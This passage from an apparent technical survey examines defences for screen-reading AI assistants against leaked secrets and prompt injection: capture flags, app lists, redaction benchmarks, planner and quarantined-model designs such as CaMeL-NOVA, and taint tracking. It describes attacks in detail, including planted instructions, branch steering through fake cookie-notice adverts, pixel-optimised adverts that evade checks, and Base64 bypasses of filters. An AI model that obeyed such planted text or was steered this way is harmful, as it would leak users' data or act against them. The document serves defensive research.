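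| Red clothing, remove the person from video | 6.1 seconds late | Missed 23 later frames and wrongly altered 23 |
| Sensitive word, block sound | 1.8 seconds late | Ended 3 seconds late |
| Sensitive location, blur position | 14.2 seconds late | Ended 4.1 seconds late |

Each scene was recorded only once. The delays for people were long mainly because the camera approached them down a hallway and couldn't detect the signal until it was close. This delay should mostly disappear on a computer, because the operating system draws each window itself and can apply that window's rule from the first frame, as today's capture-blocking flags do.

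Forgery is a more relevant problem. A burglar could put up a fake sign that switches off every camera nearby, and someone else could remove a real one. Roesner and colleagues proposed signed certificates that tie each rule to a place or object. Their design also lets users override any rule.

The system follows instructions from its surroundings, which is also what goes wrong in a prompt injection, but the damage is limited because rules can only block or edit what apps receive, they have no access to files or the network, and the system applies the most restrictive combination when they conflict. A hostile sign can therefore block the camera feed but can't make the system send anyone a photograph. A screen-reading assistant could treat web pages the same way, by following a page's instruction not to record it and ignoring any other instructions.

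### Why these designs did not spread

A post about Darkly from Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, said the researchers hoped companies would build such protections into their platforms. Alcalde's *Who Will Watch the Watchers?* (2014) reports that Vitaly Shmatikov expected the approach to become widespread, but it apparently didn't. Kim, Goutam and colleagues later studied 17 augmented reality systems and 45 popular apps, and still found apps that had far more sensor data than they needed.

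Suman Jana, who worked on both 2013 designs, told Alcalde that most companies have no incentive to fix privacy problems unless someone forces them to. That seems plausible, since the platform's owner would have to build and maintain every recognizer, developers would lose flexibility, and few customers would notice the difference. Speed was probably not the obstacle, because both designs ran at close to normal speed. The products that made the problem look urgent also faded. Google stopped selling the first version of its Glass headset to consumers in 2015, and Microsoft stopped making the Kinect in 2017.

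A further reason, and a more important one for screen-reading assistants, is that they handle a wider range of tasks than Kinect games. Four recognizers were enough for Kinect because the games all did much the same thing. A general assistant's selling point is that the user can ask it anything, so nobody can list in advance what information it will need. To answer a question about yesterday's planning document, for example, it needs the document's text.

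A recognizer that returns only a list of joint positions protects against injection as well as overcollection, because the list can't contain an instruction. If the recognizer returns text, it passes on any planted instruction along with everything else. Computer History has roughly this weakness. Leaving out pictures keeps out faces and photographs, but most of the passwords and instructions are in text.

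Narrow assistants could still use the 2013 approach. For example, a tool that only offers help when a program crashes could use a recognizer that reports the program's name and an error number. For broader uses, *What you mark is what apps see* describes a design that lets users mark the areas an app may see through the camera. The design ran at close to real time on a Nexus 5, a phone from 2013. Microsoft's Project Pantheon applies a similar idea to the screen, saving only what the user selects. Neither design has to predict what an app will need, but a user who selects each item is no longer using continuous capture.

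## Limiting what the assistant may see and keep

An assistant can't leak a password it never saw or obey an instruction it never read. Restricting capture is therefore the simplest form of isolation, which means designing a system so that untrusted content can't reach the component that decides or acts. Keeping the user's secrets from the assistant and keeping strangers' instructions from it are separate goals. Suppose a user has a bank statement open in one app and the soup recipe, with its line about the turnip, open in a browser. Excluding the banking app hides the balance but not the turnip line, and excluding the browser does the opposite.

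### Apps that opt out of screenshots

An app can ask the operating system to leave its windows out of screenshots. On Windows, it does this by calling SetWindowDisplayAffinity with the value WDA_MONITOR, so that the window's content appears only on the monitor. Microsoft suggests this to developers who want to keep content out of Recall, which then records an empty window.

Signal's desktop app has blocked screenshots by default on Windows 11 since May 2025. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft gave apps like Signal no way to block only Recall, so Signal had to block every screenshot, including those the user wants. The block may also interfere with some screen readers and magnifiers. Users can switch it off after a warning. It covers only one computer, so the other person's machine may still record the same conversation.

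Browsers have a narrower option, which is to mark a window as private so that Recall skips it but ordinary screenshots still work. Microsoft limits this to apps that have registered with Windows to open web links. Brave announced in July 2025 that it would mark every tab as private from version 1.81. In *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, Sahib credits Signal as part of the inspiration. AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, began blocking Recall the same month. According to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*, the company worried that Recall might capture a private chat or a form containing a credit card number.

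The Windows flag works against software that respects it, such as Recall, but is a weak barrier against malware. Microsoft says the flag does not guarantee protection, and a company engineer called it "just an obstacle, not a security measure" (Microsoft, 2013).

Android apps can set a similar flag. Signal's *Screen Security* page describes a setting that prevents screenshots of Signal on the user's own phone. The Pixnapping attack got around this setting because it never took a screenshot.

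The macOS equivalent seems to be the least reliable. According to IOTools, only the app that owns a window can set its sharing type to "none". But a developer reported in *On macOS 15.4+, NSWindow with kCGWindowSharingStateSharingNone still captured by ScreenCaptureKit* (2025) that Apple's own screen-recording framework captured such a window anyway. IOTools also found the setting unreliable on recent macOS versions. These are individual developers' reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

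Letting apps opt out of screen capture is suited to protecting secrets, because a banking app's developers know that it displays balances and have a reason to hide them. It does little against injections, because an attacker wants the assistant to capture the page and has no reason to opt out. Any protection against injections is a side effect, as when Brave keeps hostile web pages out of Recall by blocking it from capturing any page.

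### Capture through accessibility features

The flags control pictures of a window, but Computer History reads text through the Mac's accessibility features, so a flag that blanks a screenshot probably wouldn't keep a chat out of its record. An app could leave its text out of the accessibility tree, but then a blind user's screen reader couldn't read it aloud.

What the assistant can't see or keep depends mostly on the operating system and the assistant's own rules. According to Kaspersky, OpenAI says Computer History never scans private browsing windows. A video call normally leaves only the meeting window's title in the record, but live captions turn the conversation into text the assistant can read. A participant could then presumably plant an instruction by saying it aloud.

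Kaspersky also points out that disappearing messages don't help if the recipient's assistant has already summarised them. The sender can't know that the summary exists.

### Lists, private windows and pause buttons

Users can restrict what the assistant records with an exclusion list, which names the apps and websites it may not record, or an inclusion list, which names the only ones it may. Computer History offers both, and Recall has an exclusion list.

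An exclusion list fails when the user forgets to add something, and Recall can capture content even from sites on its list. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* warns that parts of an excluded website can still appear in snapshots when another page embeds them. If a user excludes a social network because strangers post there, Recall can still record those posts when a news article displays them. Snapshots can also show the site's name in the browser's tab list or history. Recall can exclude specific websites only in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome.

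An inclusion list is safer than an exclusion list because the assistant doesn't record apps the user forgot to list. It is also less convenient, since the user has to add every app that might be useful later. Exclusion lists need upkeep too. Kaspersky advises Computer History users to exclude private messaging and finance apps, and to check what the feature has been tracking at least a couple of times a week.

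Private windows and pause buttons require the user to anticipate a problem, which people may do before looking up a medical condition but hardly anyone would do before opening a recipe. A single capture on request requires less foresight because the user can look at the window first. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* describes a "Now" option that takes one snapshot, still applies the filters, and doesn't save the result unless the user has turned on saving.

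The ratings below are judgements based on how the controls work, and no experiment has compared them.

| Control | Keeping secrets out | Keeping planted instructions out |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion list | Strong, if the listed apps show few secrets | Strong only if strangers can't write in the listed apps |
| Exclusion list | Good for known places, such as a bank | Weak, because nobody can list every hostile page |
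| Private-window rule | Good if the user plans ahead | Weak, because attacks appear in ordinary windows |
| Pause button | Good if the user remembers it | Weak, because the user rarely expects an attack |
| Single capture on request | Good, because the user can check the window first | Better than continuous capture, but the user may miss hidden or off-screen text |

These controls all reduce the number of third-party items the assistant reads, and therefore the expected number of untargeted hijacks. They do much less against an attacker targeting a particular user, because the attacker can send text to whichever app the assistant can still read. For many people that app is email, which is also one of the apps they would most want an assistant to read.

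### Apple's new permissions for Mac apps

A list in an assistant's settings works only if the assistant's software follows it. The operating system can enforce a limit from outside the assistant. Apple began tightening its controls in late 2026, partly because of AI agents.

AppleInsider's *Apple moves to protect private Mac data from overreaching AI apps* (2026) covered the first announcement on 2 October. The announcement concerned Full Disk Access, a permission that largely bypasses the Mac's privacy controls so that backup apps can work. Apple wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed users' files, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Apple expected the risk to "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable, according to the text reproduced in Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026).

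Heer thinks Apple was responding to a journalist's claim that Meta's Muse agent had uploaded his messages without permission. The facts are unclear, but a developer who tried to reproduce the problem concluded that the journalist must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

Apple introduced the new controls that November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. In the previous version, a single switch could let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to a description quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). Apple split the switch into two settings. Accessibility is for assistive technologies such as screen readers, while System & App Protection Override is for apps that automate tasks or control other apps. The second setting lets a user give an agent access to Mail but not Messages.

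Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that users can also make an app ask each time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another through the override. Some early testers disliked the indicator because they couldn't dismiss it.

*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes a new dialog that makes Full Disk Access harder to grant. The default is to choose particular folders. A user who wants to grant everything must click a separate red button for each type of data and then enter a password. Tsai, a Mac software developer, objects that apps cannot tell the system which folders they need. He also wants a read-only option. That would stop a hijacked assistant from altering the user's files, although the assistant could still leak them.

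Separating assistive technology from automation is a promising answer to the accessibility problem, because a screen reader could keep full access while an AI agent gets less. But a recorder such as Computer History doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it isn't assistive technology and doesn't need to control anything. Apps also keep the permissions that users granted before the update, including any broad access an assistant already had. Heer notes that on the current macOS, users must exclude an app to keep Siri or Apple Intelligence from accessing it. The new dialogs, by contrast, steer other companies' apps toward inclusion lists.

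Per-app limits can also contain the damage from an injection, because an agent without access to Messages can't be tricked into sending a file through it.

### Removing part of a window

Controls that cover a whole app are too coarse when a window contains both a secret and something the user wants help with. Redaction removes only the sensitive part, but the software has to find that part first.

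AI models are bad at identifying private items on desktop screens. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on agents' task screenshots in which people had marked the private items.

| | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Found the private items | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Found them and labelled them all correctly | 8.8% | 0.6% |

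An item counted as found only if the model gave its text and drew a box that closely matched the one people had drawn. This is strict, but a redactor needs accurate boxes to cover the right part of a picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that PC screens are harder because they are denser and contain more text.

PerceptFence, the design by Negi and Beshane for filtering screen shares, uses fixed rules in place of a model. It has three controls, called observe, retain and say. In the earlier example of a terminal showing a support ticket number, an API key and a hostile sentence, they would work as follows:

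1. The capture software extracts the text and treats all of it as untrusted.
2. The observe control lets the ticket number through and replaces both the key and the hostile sentence with placeholders. Only then does the model receive the text.
3. The retain control lets the assistant's memory keep the ticket number but rejects any entry containing the key.
4. The say control checks the model's draft reply and holds it back if the key is still recoverable from it.

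A log records these decisions without storing the key. The part that checks replies never receives the screen text, so a planted instruction can't influence it directly.

Negi and Beshane built only some of this. Their prototype has no live capture, no memory that lasts between sessions and no real AI model. Its retain control is also cruder than the example suggests. When a rule forbids saving something, the prototype withholds all the text from the model for that turn.

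The controls on what the assistant may retain and say make sense as backups, but there is no evidence yet that they add protection. In a test on 9,600 disguised secrets and instructions, redaction alone neutralised 39.8%, the same share as the full system.

### A test on rendered screens

Negi and Beshane then tested redaction on 480 synthetic screens like those a software developer might share when asking for help, such as terminals, error logs and customer records. They rendered each screen in a real browser, sometimes with compression to imitate a video call, and extracted the text with character-recognition software. They wrote their redaction rules using five types of screen, froze the rules, and held back three other types for the final test.

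The researchers compared PerceptFence with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, and gitleaks, which looks for passwords and keys in code. A separate program checked whether the planted secrets could still be recovered from each tool's output.

| Tool | Secrets neutralised, all screens | Secrets neutralised, held-out types | Task text kept, held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptFence | 0.918 | 0.974 | 0.763 |
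| Presidio | 0.581 | 0.459 | 0.815 |
| gitleaks | 0.179 | 0.090 | 1.000 |

PerceptFence did even better on the held-out types, so its rules weren't simply fitted to the screens used to write them. But the comparison probably favours PerceptFence, because the same researchers wrote the screens, the rules and the checking program. Gitleaks also couldn't find the personal data, because it isn't designed to look for it.

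PerceptFence lost nearly a quarter of the task text on the held-out types, mostly because of two mistakes. It removed the name of a database secret, which is only a label, all 50 times it appeared. It also removed a server's address all 45 times because the login "deploy@10.0.4.12" looks like an email address. An assistant that doesn't know which server the user means can't give much help with a broken connection to it.

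It caught 49% of people's names, compared with 73% for Presidio, because names in ordinary text follow no pattern. It also missed 9 of 26 private keys because the character-recognition software had turned the hyphens around them into long dashes, which the rule didn't match.

The 0.918 covers only 968 of the 1,560 secrets planted. Negi and Beshane left out the other 592 because the character-recognition software had garbled them. A model that looks at the picture directly might still read some of those. To prevent that, a product would have to cover part of the picture as well as edit the extracted text.

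If the 92% success rate held on a real desktop under continuous capture, someone who displayed ten secrets a day would still expose about four to the assistant in a five-day week.

### Why instructions are harder to redact

The rendered-screen test included planted secrets and personal data but no hostile instructions. The earlier text test included such instructions, and PerceptFence neutralised 91.7% of those wrapped in other text. The wrapping left each instruction's wording unchanged, so the result shows only that the rules can find familiar wording inside a longer passage. Negi and Beshane didn't test rewordings, and they make no claim about whether a model would obey the instructions that got through. PerceptFence caught nothing written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

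Adding filter rules is likely to help more with secrets than with instructions. Many API keys begin with a fixed prefix, and a payment card number includes a check digit that rules out nine in ten random numbers. The companies that issue keys and cards have little reason to disguise them. But an attacker chooses the wording of an instruction and can change it whenever a filter catches it.

A pattern-based redactor would probably miss secrets that have no fixed format, such as a diagnosis in an email or an unannounced merger. Users often know which apps contain such secrets and can exclude those apps. Excluding apps is less effective against planted instructions, which can appear in any app that displays other people's text.

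A stricter filter for instructions would also remove text the user needs, such as recipe steps, because a hostile instruction can be worded just like a legitimate one.

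## Separating planning from looking at the screen

Besides limiting what the assistant captures, developers can split its work between two models. The first reads the screen, including any hostile text, but only the second, which never sees the screen, decides what the assistant does.

### The planner and the quarantined model

Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023. The planner receives the user's request and writes a plan, a program listing the actions to take. Ordinary software then runs the plan. When a step needs information from the screen, the software sends a question to the quarantined model, which reads the screen and returns an answer. The software stores the answer for later steps to use but never passes it to the planner. The quarantined model can't take any actions.

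Suppose a user asks for a shopping list from the soup recipe. The plan might get the ingredients from the quarantined model and show them to the user as a list. If the recipe's author has planted an instruction to email him the user's bank statement, the quarantined model may follow it, but the plan has no step that sends email. A planted instruction to add a turnip is harder to stop, because the quarantined model can include a turnip among the ingredients and the plan will put it on the list.

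The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means only the planner determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. This holds even if the quarantined model obeys every instruction it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a call the plan doesn't contain or the attacker corrupts a value the plan uses. Control-flow integrity prevents the extra calls, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from corrupting values.

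Corrupted values matter more when an agent operates a screen than when it calls named tools. A tool called "send email" always sends email, but a click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on where it lands. In a two-model agent, the quarantined model supplies the click's position.

### One task in CaMeL-NOVA

A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for whatever might be on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) showed that this is possible for many computer tasks. Its system, CaMeL-NOVA, extends CaMeL, a two-model design for agents that use text-based tools. The planner writes the whole plan before anything looks at the screen, and is instructed to organise it into observing, verifying and acting.

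One of their test tasks is "Browse the natural products database." The browser is already open at drugs.com, but the planner doesn't know this. A plan that GPT-5 wrote for the task works as follows:

1. Observe: the quarantined model describes whether the screen shows a website, an empty search page or the desktop.
2. Verify: another isolated model call compares the description with each of the three possibilities and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
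3. Act: if a website is open, the agent finds the site's own search box and types "natural products database". If it sees the desktop, it opens a browser first. If it sees an empty search page, it searches the web.

After searching the site, the agent observes and verifies again. If the results look irrelevant, it tries a web search. The plan also includes a routine for closing cookie notices, with four descriptions of the button and two ways of finding each.

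The page the user wanted was on drugs.com, under a list of drug categories. The planner had no access to that information, so it searched the web for COCONUT, a different natural products database that the model had learned about in training.

Preparing for so many situations makes the plans long. The table compares their average size with that of CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use typed tools, which accept only fixed kinds of input.

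| Average per plan | CaMeL-NOVA, operating a screen | CaMeL, typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 213 | 52 |
| Tool calls | 41 | 5 |
| Branches | 40 | 4 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 24 | 2 |

Roughly half of the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. The 24 branches in the last row matter most for security because a hostile page can influence them.

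### How much the agent can still do

CaMeL-NOVA kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. This figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With CaMeL-NOVA, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Using the 57% figure means assuming that something can identify the successful attempt. On a real computer, the failed attempts might also have changed files or settings.

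The researchers also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but this compares three attempts with the defence to one attempt without it. On the 339 tasks that software could check, the small model UI-TARS completed 60 in one attempt without the defence. With the defence, it completed 51 in one attempt and 77 in three.

Later tests by other groups found larger losses. Seip and colleagues ran the system on 36 OSWorld tasks. It completed 8.3% of them, compared with 58.3% for an undefended agent, although none of their attacks on it succeeded. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 400 website tasks, where it completed 13.2% and an undefended agent completed 55.1%. Both groups were promoting their own systems, and they used different models and settings. Still, in the *Secure-CUA* test the system completed about a quarter as many tasks as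 the undefended agent, which is close to the 28% that Foerster and colleagues found for first attempts.

Better planners would probably help. In a small comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the weakest two completed four each. But *APEX* (2026) points out that strict separation can't express a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks an assistant to install a program by following the steps on a web page, the planner can't write those steps without seeing the page.

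The separation has a privacy benefit. A company's large model can write the plan without receiving the user's screen, which a smaller model reads on the user's own machine.

### Branch steering

In a branch steering attack, a hostile page misleads the quarantined model, sending the agent down a path that the plan allows but the user wouldn't want. Foerster and colleagues exploited the routine for closing cookie notices, because nearly every browsing plan needs one. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. When the agent looked for a notice to close, the quarantined model returned the position of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website.

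The attack worked every time if the plan's cookie routine closely resembled the researchers' sample. It failed against some plans that searched specifically for a button, because a standard Google advert can contain an image and a link but no real button. Advertising hosts usually check where a link leads, so the researchers also built a version that first sends the agent to a harmless website with unchecked adverts, where a second fake notice leads to the attacker's page. The quarantined model has no information about which page the agent should be on, so it has no basis for flagging the redirect.

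The researchers then tried two checks on the quarantined model's answers. DOM Consistency has another model compare the proposed click with the page's underlying structure. Multi-Modal Consensus adds a model from a different company to compare the answer with the screenshot.

| Check | Type of advert | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | Standard image advert | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
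| Multi-Modal Consensus | Advert with its own HTML code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Neither result is good enough to rely on. Most of the false alarms came from browser tasks, where each check flagged three of eight. The researchers counted false alarms over up to five attempts per task. Adding both checks also raised CaMeL-NOVA's token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an undefended agent.

An advert with optimised pixels got past both checks. It made the quarantined model choose a link to a particular drug, with the plausible explanation that the drug was a natural product. A drug company could use such an advert to attract visits from AI agents.

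Choudhary and colleagues found that an attacker can misdirect the agent without changing which branch of the plan it follows. They asked the agent to upvote a forum post and planted content that made the quarantined model return the position of another post's downvote button. The agent cast the wrong vote in four of five runs. Control-flow integrity held throughout, because the agent carried out the click that the plan specified.

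These attacks can still do much less than an ordinary injection. To steal data, an attacker needs a plan that already reads something private and later sends something out, and must mislead the quarantined model at both steps. The attack on Operator showed that typing into a web page can send data out, so more plans may meet this condition than it first appears. But when a user asks for a summary of a page, the plan has no step that sends anything out, and nothing on the page can add one.

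### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Newer designs recover some of the lost performance by showing the planner the trusted parts of the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that replaces reviews, comments and adverts with labelled placeholders. The planner can query the quarantined model about a hidden part, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the attacks the researchers adapted from an existing benchmark succeeded, but tasks cost up to 1.84 times as much.

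Choudhary and colleagues' system, Secure-CUA, writes a short new program at every step that specifies which questions to ask about the hidden content and how the agent may use the answers. A separate model then locates the click on the masked screen, so an advert can't attract the click. In tests without attacks, Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 55.1%, but took about three times as long. The researchers base their security claim on a proof that assumes the masks cover everything an attacker could have written.

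That assumption is hard to satisfy automatically. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their masking rules by hand for four websites. When Seip and colleagues had language models write the rules using Nikolić and colleagues' method, 37% to 44% of the free text from outsiders stayed visible. Seip and colleagues' own method left none visible, but it hid more than half of the trusted content. A continuous recorder would need such rules for every app and website its user opens.

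### When nobody has stated a task

All of these designs start from a request that the attacker can't change. CaMeL-NOVA is safe from added instructions because it bases its initial plan on that request, not on the screen. The proactive assistant Coco instead infers the task from the screen, so anyone who can write on the screen can influence the plan. The software would then enforce the whole plan, including any part that came from the attacker.

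It is also unclear what counts as an attack when the assistant has no assigned task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests. It tells strangers when the user is free, as the user intended, so an injection leaks data only if it reveals something that an ordinary request couldn't. This definition compares the assistant's behaviour with what it would have done anyway for the task, and there is no such baseline for an assistant that invents its own tasks.

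But many background assistants do have a task. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes agents that run on a schedule, for example to check the inbox for urgent emails. A system-generated prompt starts each run, but a planner could work from the instruction the user gave earlier.

The design could also work for questions about a screen record. If a user asks for yesterday's planning document, the planner could write a plan in which the quarantined model searches the summaries and returns a file name. The agent might open the wrong file, but a sentence in the summaries couldn't make it send the file to anyone. However, the planner could no longer learn the user's habits and preferences from the record, which was much of Chronicle's purpose.

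An assistant that guesses what the user wants has no stated task to work from, so it needs a substitute. One option is a fixed list of permitted actions, such as drafting text, opening a file and setting a reminder. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Intent Profile, which records the limits set by the organisation, the agent's role and its developer, and so gives the software a trusted standard that doesn't come from the screen. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes narrower permissions that last for a single task, but these also require a task that the user authorised.

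A fixed list of actions works like a plan whose branches depend on what is on the screen. An attacker could trigger any action on the list at a bad moment and with bad values, so the list has to exclude anything that would be harmful then. That probably rules out sending, paying and deleting, which would make the assistant much less useful.

Another option is to have the user approve each proposal, which turns the assistant's guess into a request, but planted text can shape the proposal. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with an attacker who controlled only the text attached to one product and knew nothing about the user. The attacker's text included instructions to favour the product, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next steps. Simulated users' approval of the product rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in one environment, from 16% to 63% in another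 and from 27% to 61% in the third.

A proposal's personal connection to the user mattered most. Wang and colleagues replayed proposals to simulated users, who accepted 91% of those that correctly linked the product to their needs, compared with 56% of those without the link. A screen recorder captures a lot of information about its user and could presumably supply such links easily. However, no real people took part, and the product always met the user's basic requirements, so the results don't show that people would approve a plainly harmful action.

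Unwanted proposals would worsen the problem of careless approval. On Shao and colleagues' benchmark, simulated users wanted only 41% to 57% of Coco's offers of help, even after Coco had adapted to them. To protect against an injection, approval would also have to come before Coco starts preparing its help.

The most restrictive option is a watcher with no tools, which can only signal that the user might need help. The user then types the request, and the planner works from that. An attacker could trigger the signal at the wrong time, but couldn't write the task. However, the user has to explain everything again.

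The signal might also come at worse moments. Shao and colleagues tested a version of Coco's observer that produced only a yes-or-no decision, without notes on what the user was doing. It timed its offers worse in five of six comparisons, and in one of those its F1 score fell from 0.48 to 0.30. A watcher might avoid this by keeping notes that only it can read.

### Separate desktops, logged-out browsing and site limits

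Products mostly use coarser isolation, which restricts what an agent can reach, but a single model still reads the screen and chooses the actions. This limits the damage an injection can do but does not prevent the injection.

| Isolation | What it keeps from the agent | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | The user's own desktop and most of their profile | Experimental, off by default | Planted text can still redirect the agent |
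| Remote browser or virtual machine | Files on the user's computer | Used by Operator in 2025 and in research | Accounts the user logs in to there |
| Logged-out browsing | The user's online accounts | Recommended by OpenAI for Atlas in 2025 | Useless for tasks that need an account |
| Chrome's site limits | Sites unrelated to the task | Part of the design Google published in 2025 | Hostile text on a relevant site |

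Microsoft (2025) describes agent workspace as a contained environment in which an agent works on its own desktop, alongside the user. The agent runs under a separate account and has a limited view of what the user is doing. According to Windows Latest (2025), the agent can use six standard folders but needs the user's permission to access the rest of their profile. The feature began as a private preview for testers, and Microsoft still calls it experimental in the title of its support page, *Experimental Agentic Features*.

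Even in the workspace, agents can by default use any app that is available to all users of the PC, according to BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users*. In a passage quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft confirms its Windows 11 AI Agents hallucinate*, Microsoft also warns that malicious content in documents or on-screen elements "can override agent instructions", which could lead to data theft or malware installation. Many people keep their personal documents in the standard folders, so a hijacked agent could still steal them.

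A virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, can keep an agent away from the user's files, but it doesn't protect online accounts. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, but Rehberger's attack still obtained personal details from websites where he had logged in.

Logged-out browsing addresses that problem, and OpenAI recommended it to Atlas users for tasks that don't need an account. It would have stopped both the Operator attack and LayerX's theft of credentials from GitHub, since each relied on a logged-in session. But people often want an agent because it can use their email or shopping accounts.

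Nikolić and colleagues describe how Chrome limits its agent to data from sites relevant to the task. If a page embeds a frame from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model. This might well have hidden Foerster and colleagues' fake cookie notice, because adverts often load in such frames. A separate model that never reads web content also vets each action. A hostile comment on a site the user did ask about would still reach the main model. Chrome also has to know the task before it can decide which sites are relevant, so a proactive assistant would have the missing-task problem here too.

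A separate desktop suits an agent that works alone better than one that watches the user. Computer History couldn't work inside an agent workspace, because the workspace limits access to the user's desktop, which the feature is meant to record. A developer could leave the recorder outside and put only the acting agent in the workspace. But if the agent then reads the recorder's summaries, any planted text in them also enters the workspace.

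## Tracking where on-screen content came from

An agent could use a recorder's summaries more safely if each passage came with a reliable record of who wrote it, known as its provenance. Taint tracking attaches this record to the data as a label and keeps the label on every later copy or transformed version. Ordinary software checks the labels before the agent acts, so the defence doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

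### Two labels and a rule for combining them

An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may receive it. The simplest scheme labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret.

Suppose an assistant adapts a public soup recipe to the user's private allergy notes and writes a shopping list. The recipe is untrusted because a stranger wrote it, while the notes are trusted but secret. The list is both untrusted and secret, because the stranger could have influenced it and it could reveal the allergies. In general, a result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one.

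Labels can also name people. If z comes from x and y, then

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

When an assistant combines two inputs, anyone who could have influenced either one could have influenced the result, but only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

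The rule is deliberately cautious. The software can't tell which words influenced the model's answer, so it assumes that they all did, even though the recipe's turnip line may have had no effect.

The best-known predecessor of these systems is TaintDroid, which monitored in real time what Android apps did with private data. An AI assistant also needs integrity labels, which mark how far content can be trusted, because a stranger's text can change what the assistant does.

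### How Fides and CaMeL check an action

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a Microsoft system for agents that use text-based tools. It keeps a running label for everything the planner has read. Before the agent uses a tool, Fides can apply two checks:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted influenced the decision to act.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data may read it.

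An action with consequences, such as a payment, must pass the trusted-action check. For actions that only send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, requires only one of the two checks. If nothing untrusted influenced the decision, the software assumes that the user meant to share the data. Otherwise, the recipients must already have permission to read it.

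A planner that reads one hostile email would fail the trusted-action check for the rest of the session. Fides therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer questions about it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's label then becomes untrusted.

Researchers disagree about how much a planner can safely learn from a quarantined model. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let the planner act on the model's yes-or-no answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injection. Seip and colleagues reply that one bit can be enough for branch steering. Both can be right, because a false "yes" can steer the planner without containing an instruction.

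CaMeL, the system that CaMeL-NOVA extends, labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The email can't add a step to the plan, but it can supply a false address so that the reminder goes to the attacker. CaMeL treats the address as untrusted because it came from the email. If the address isn't already on a trusted list, CaMeL can ask the user before sending the reminder.

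### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly. With label checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

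| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for Fides with checks. More than two-thirds of that loss came from hiding text in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly, and the rest came from the checks. Better models should recover some of the loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

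Some of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the same behavior an injection relies on.

The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks. Someone labelling a real inbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but getting the labels right is the harder problem on a screen.

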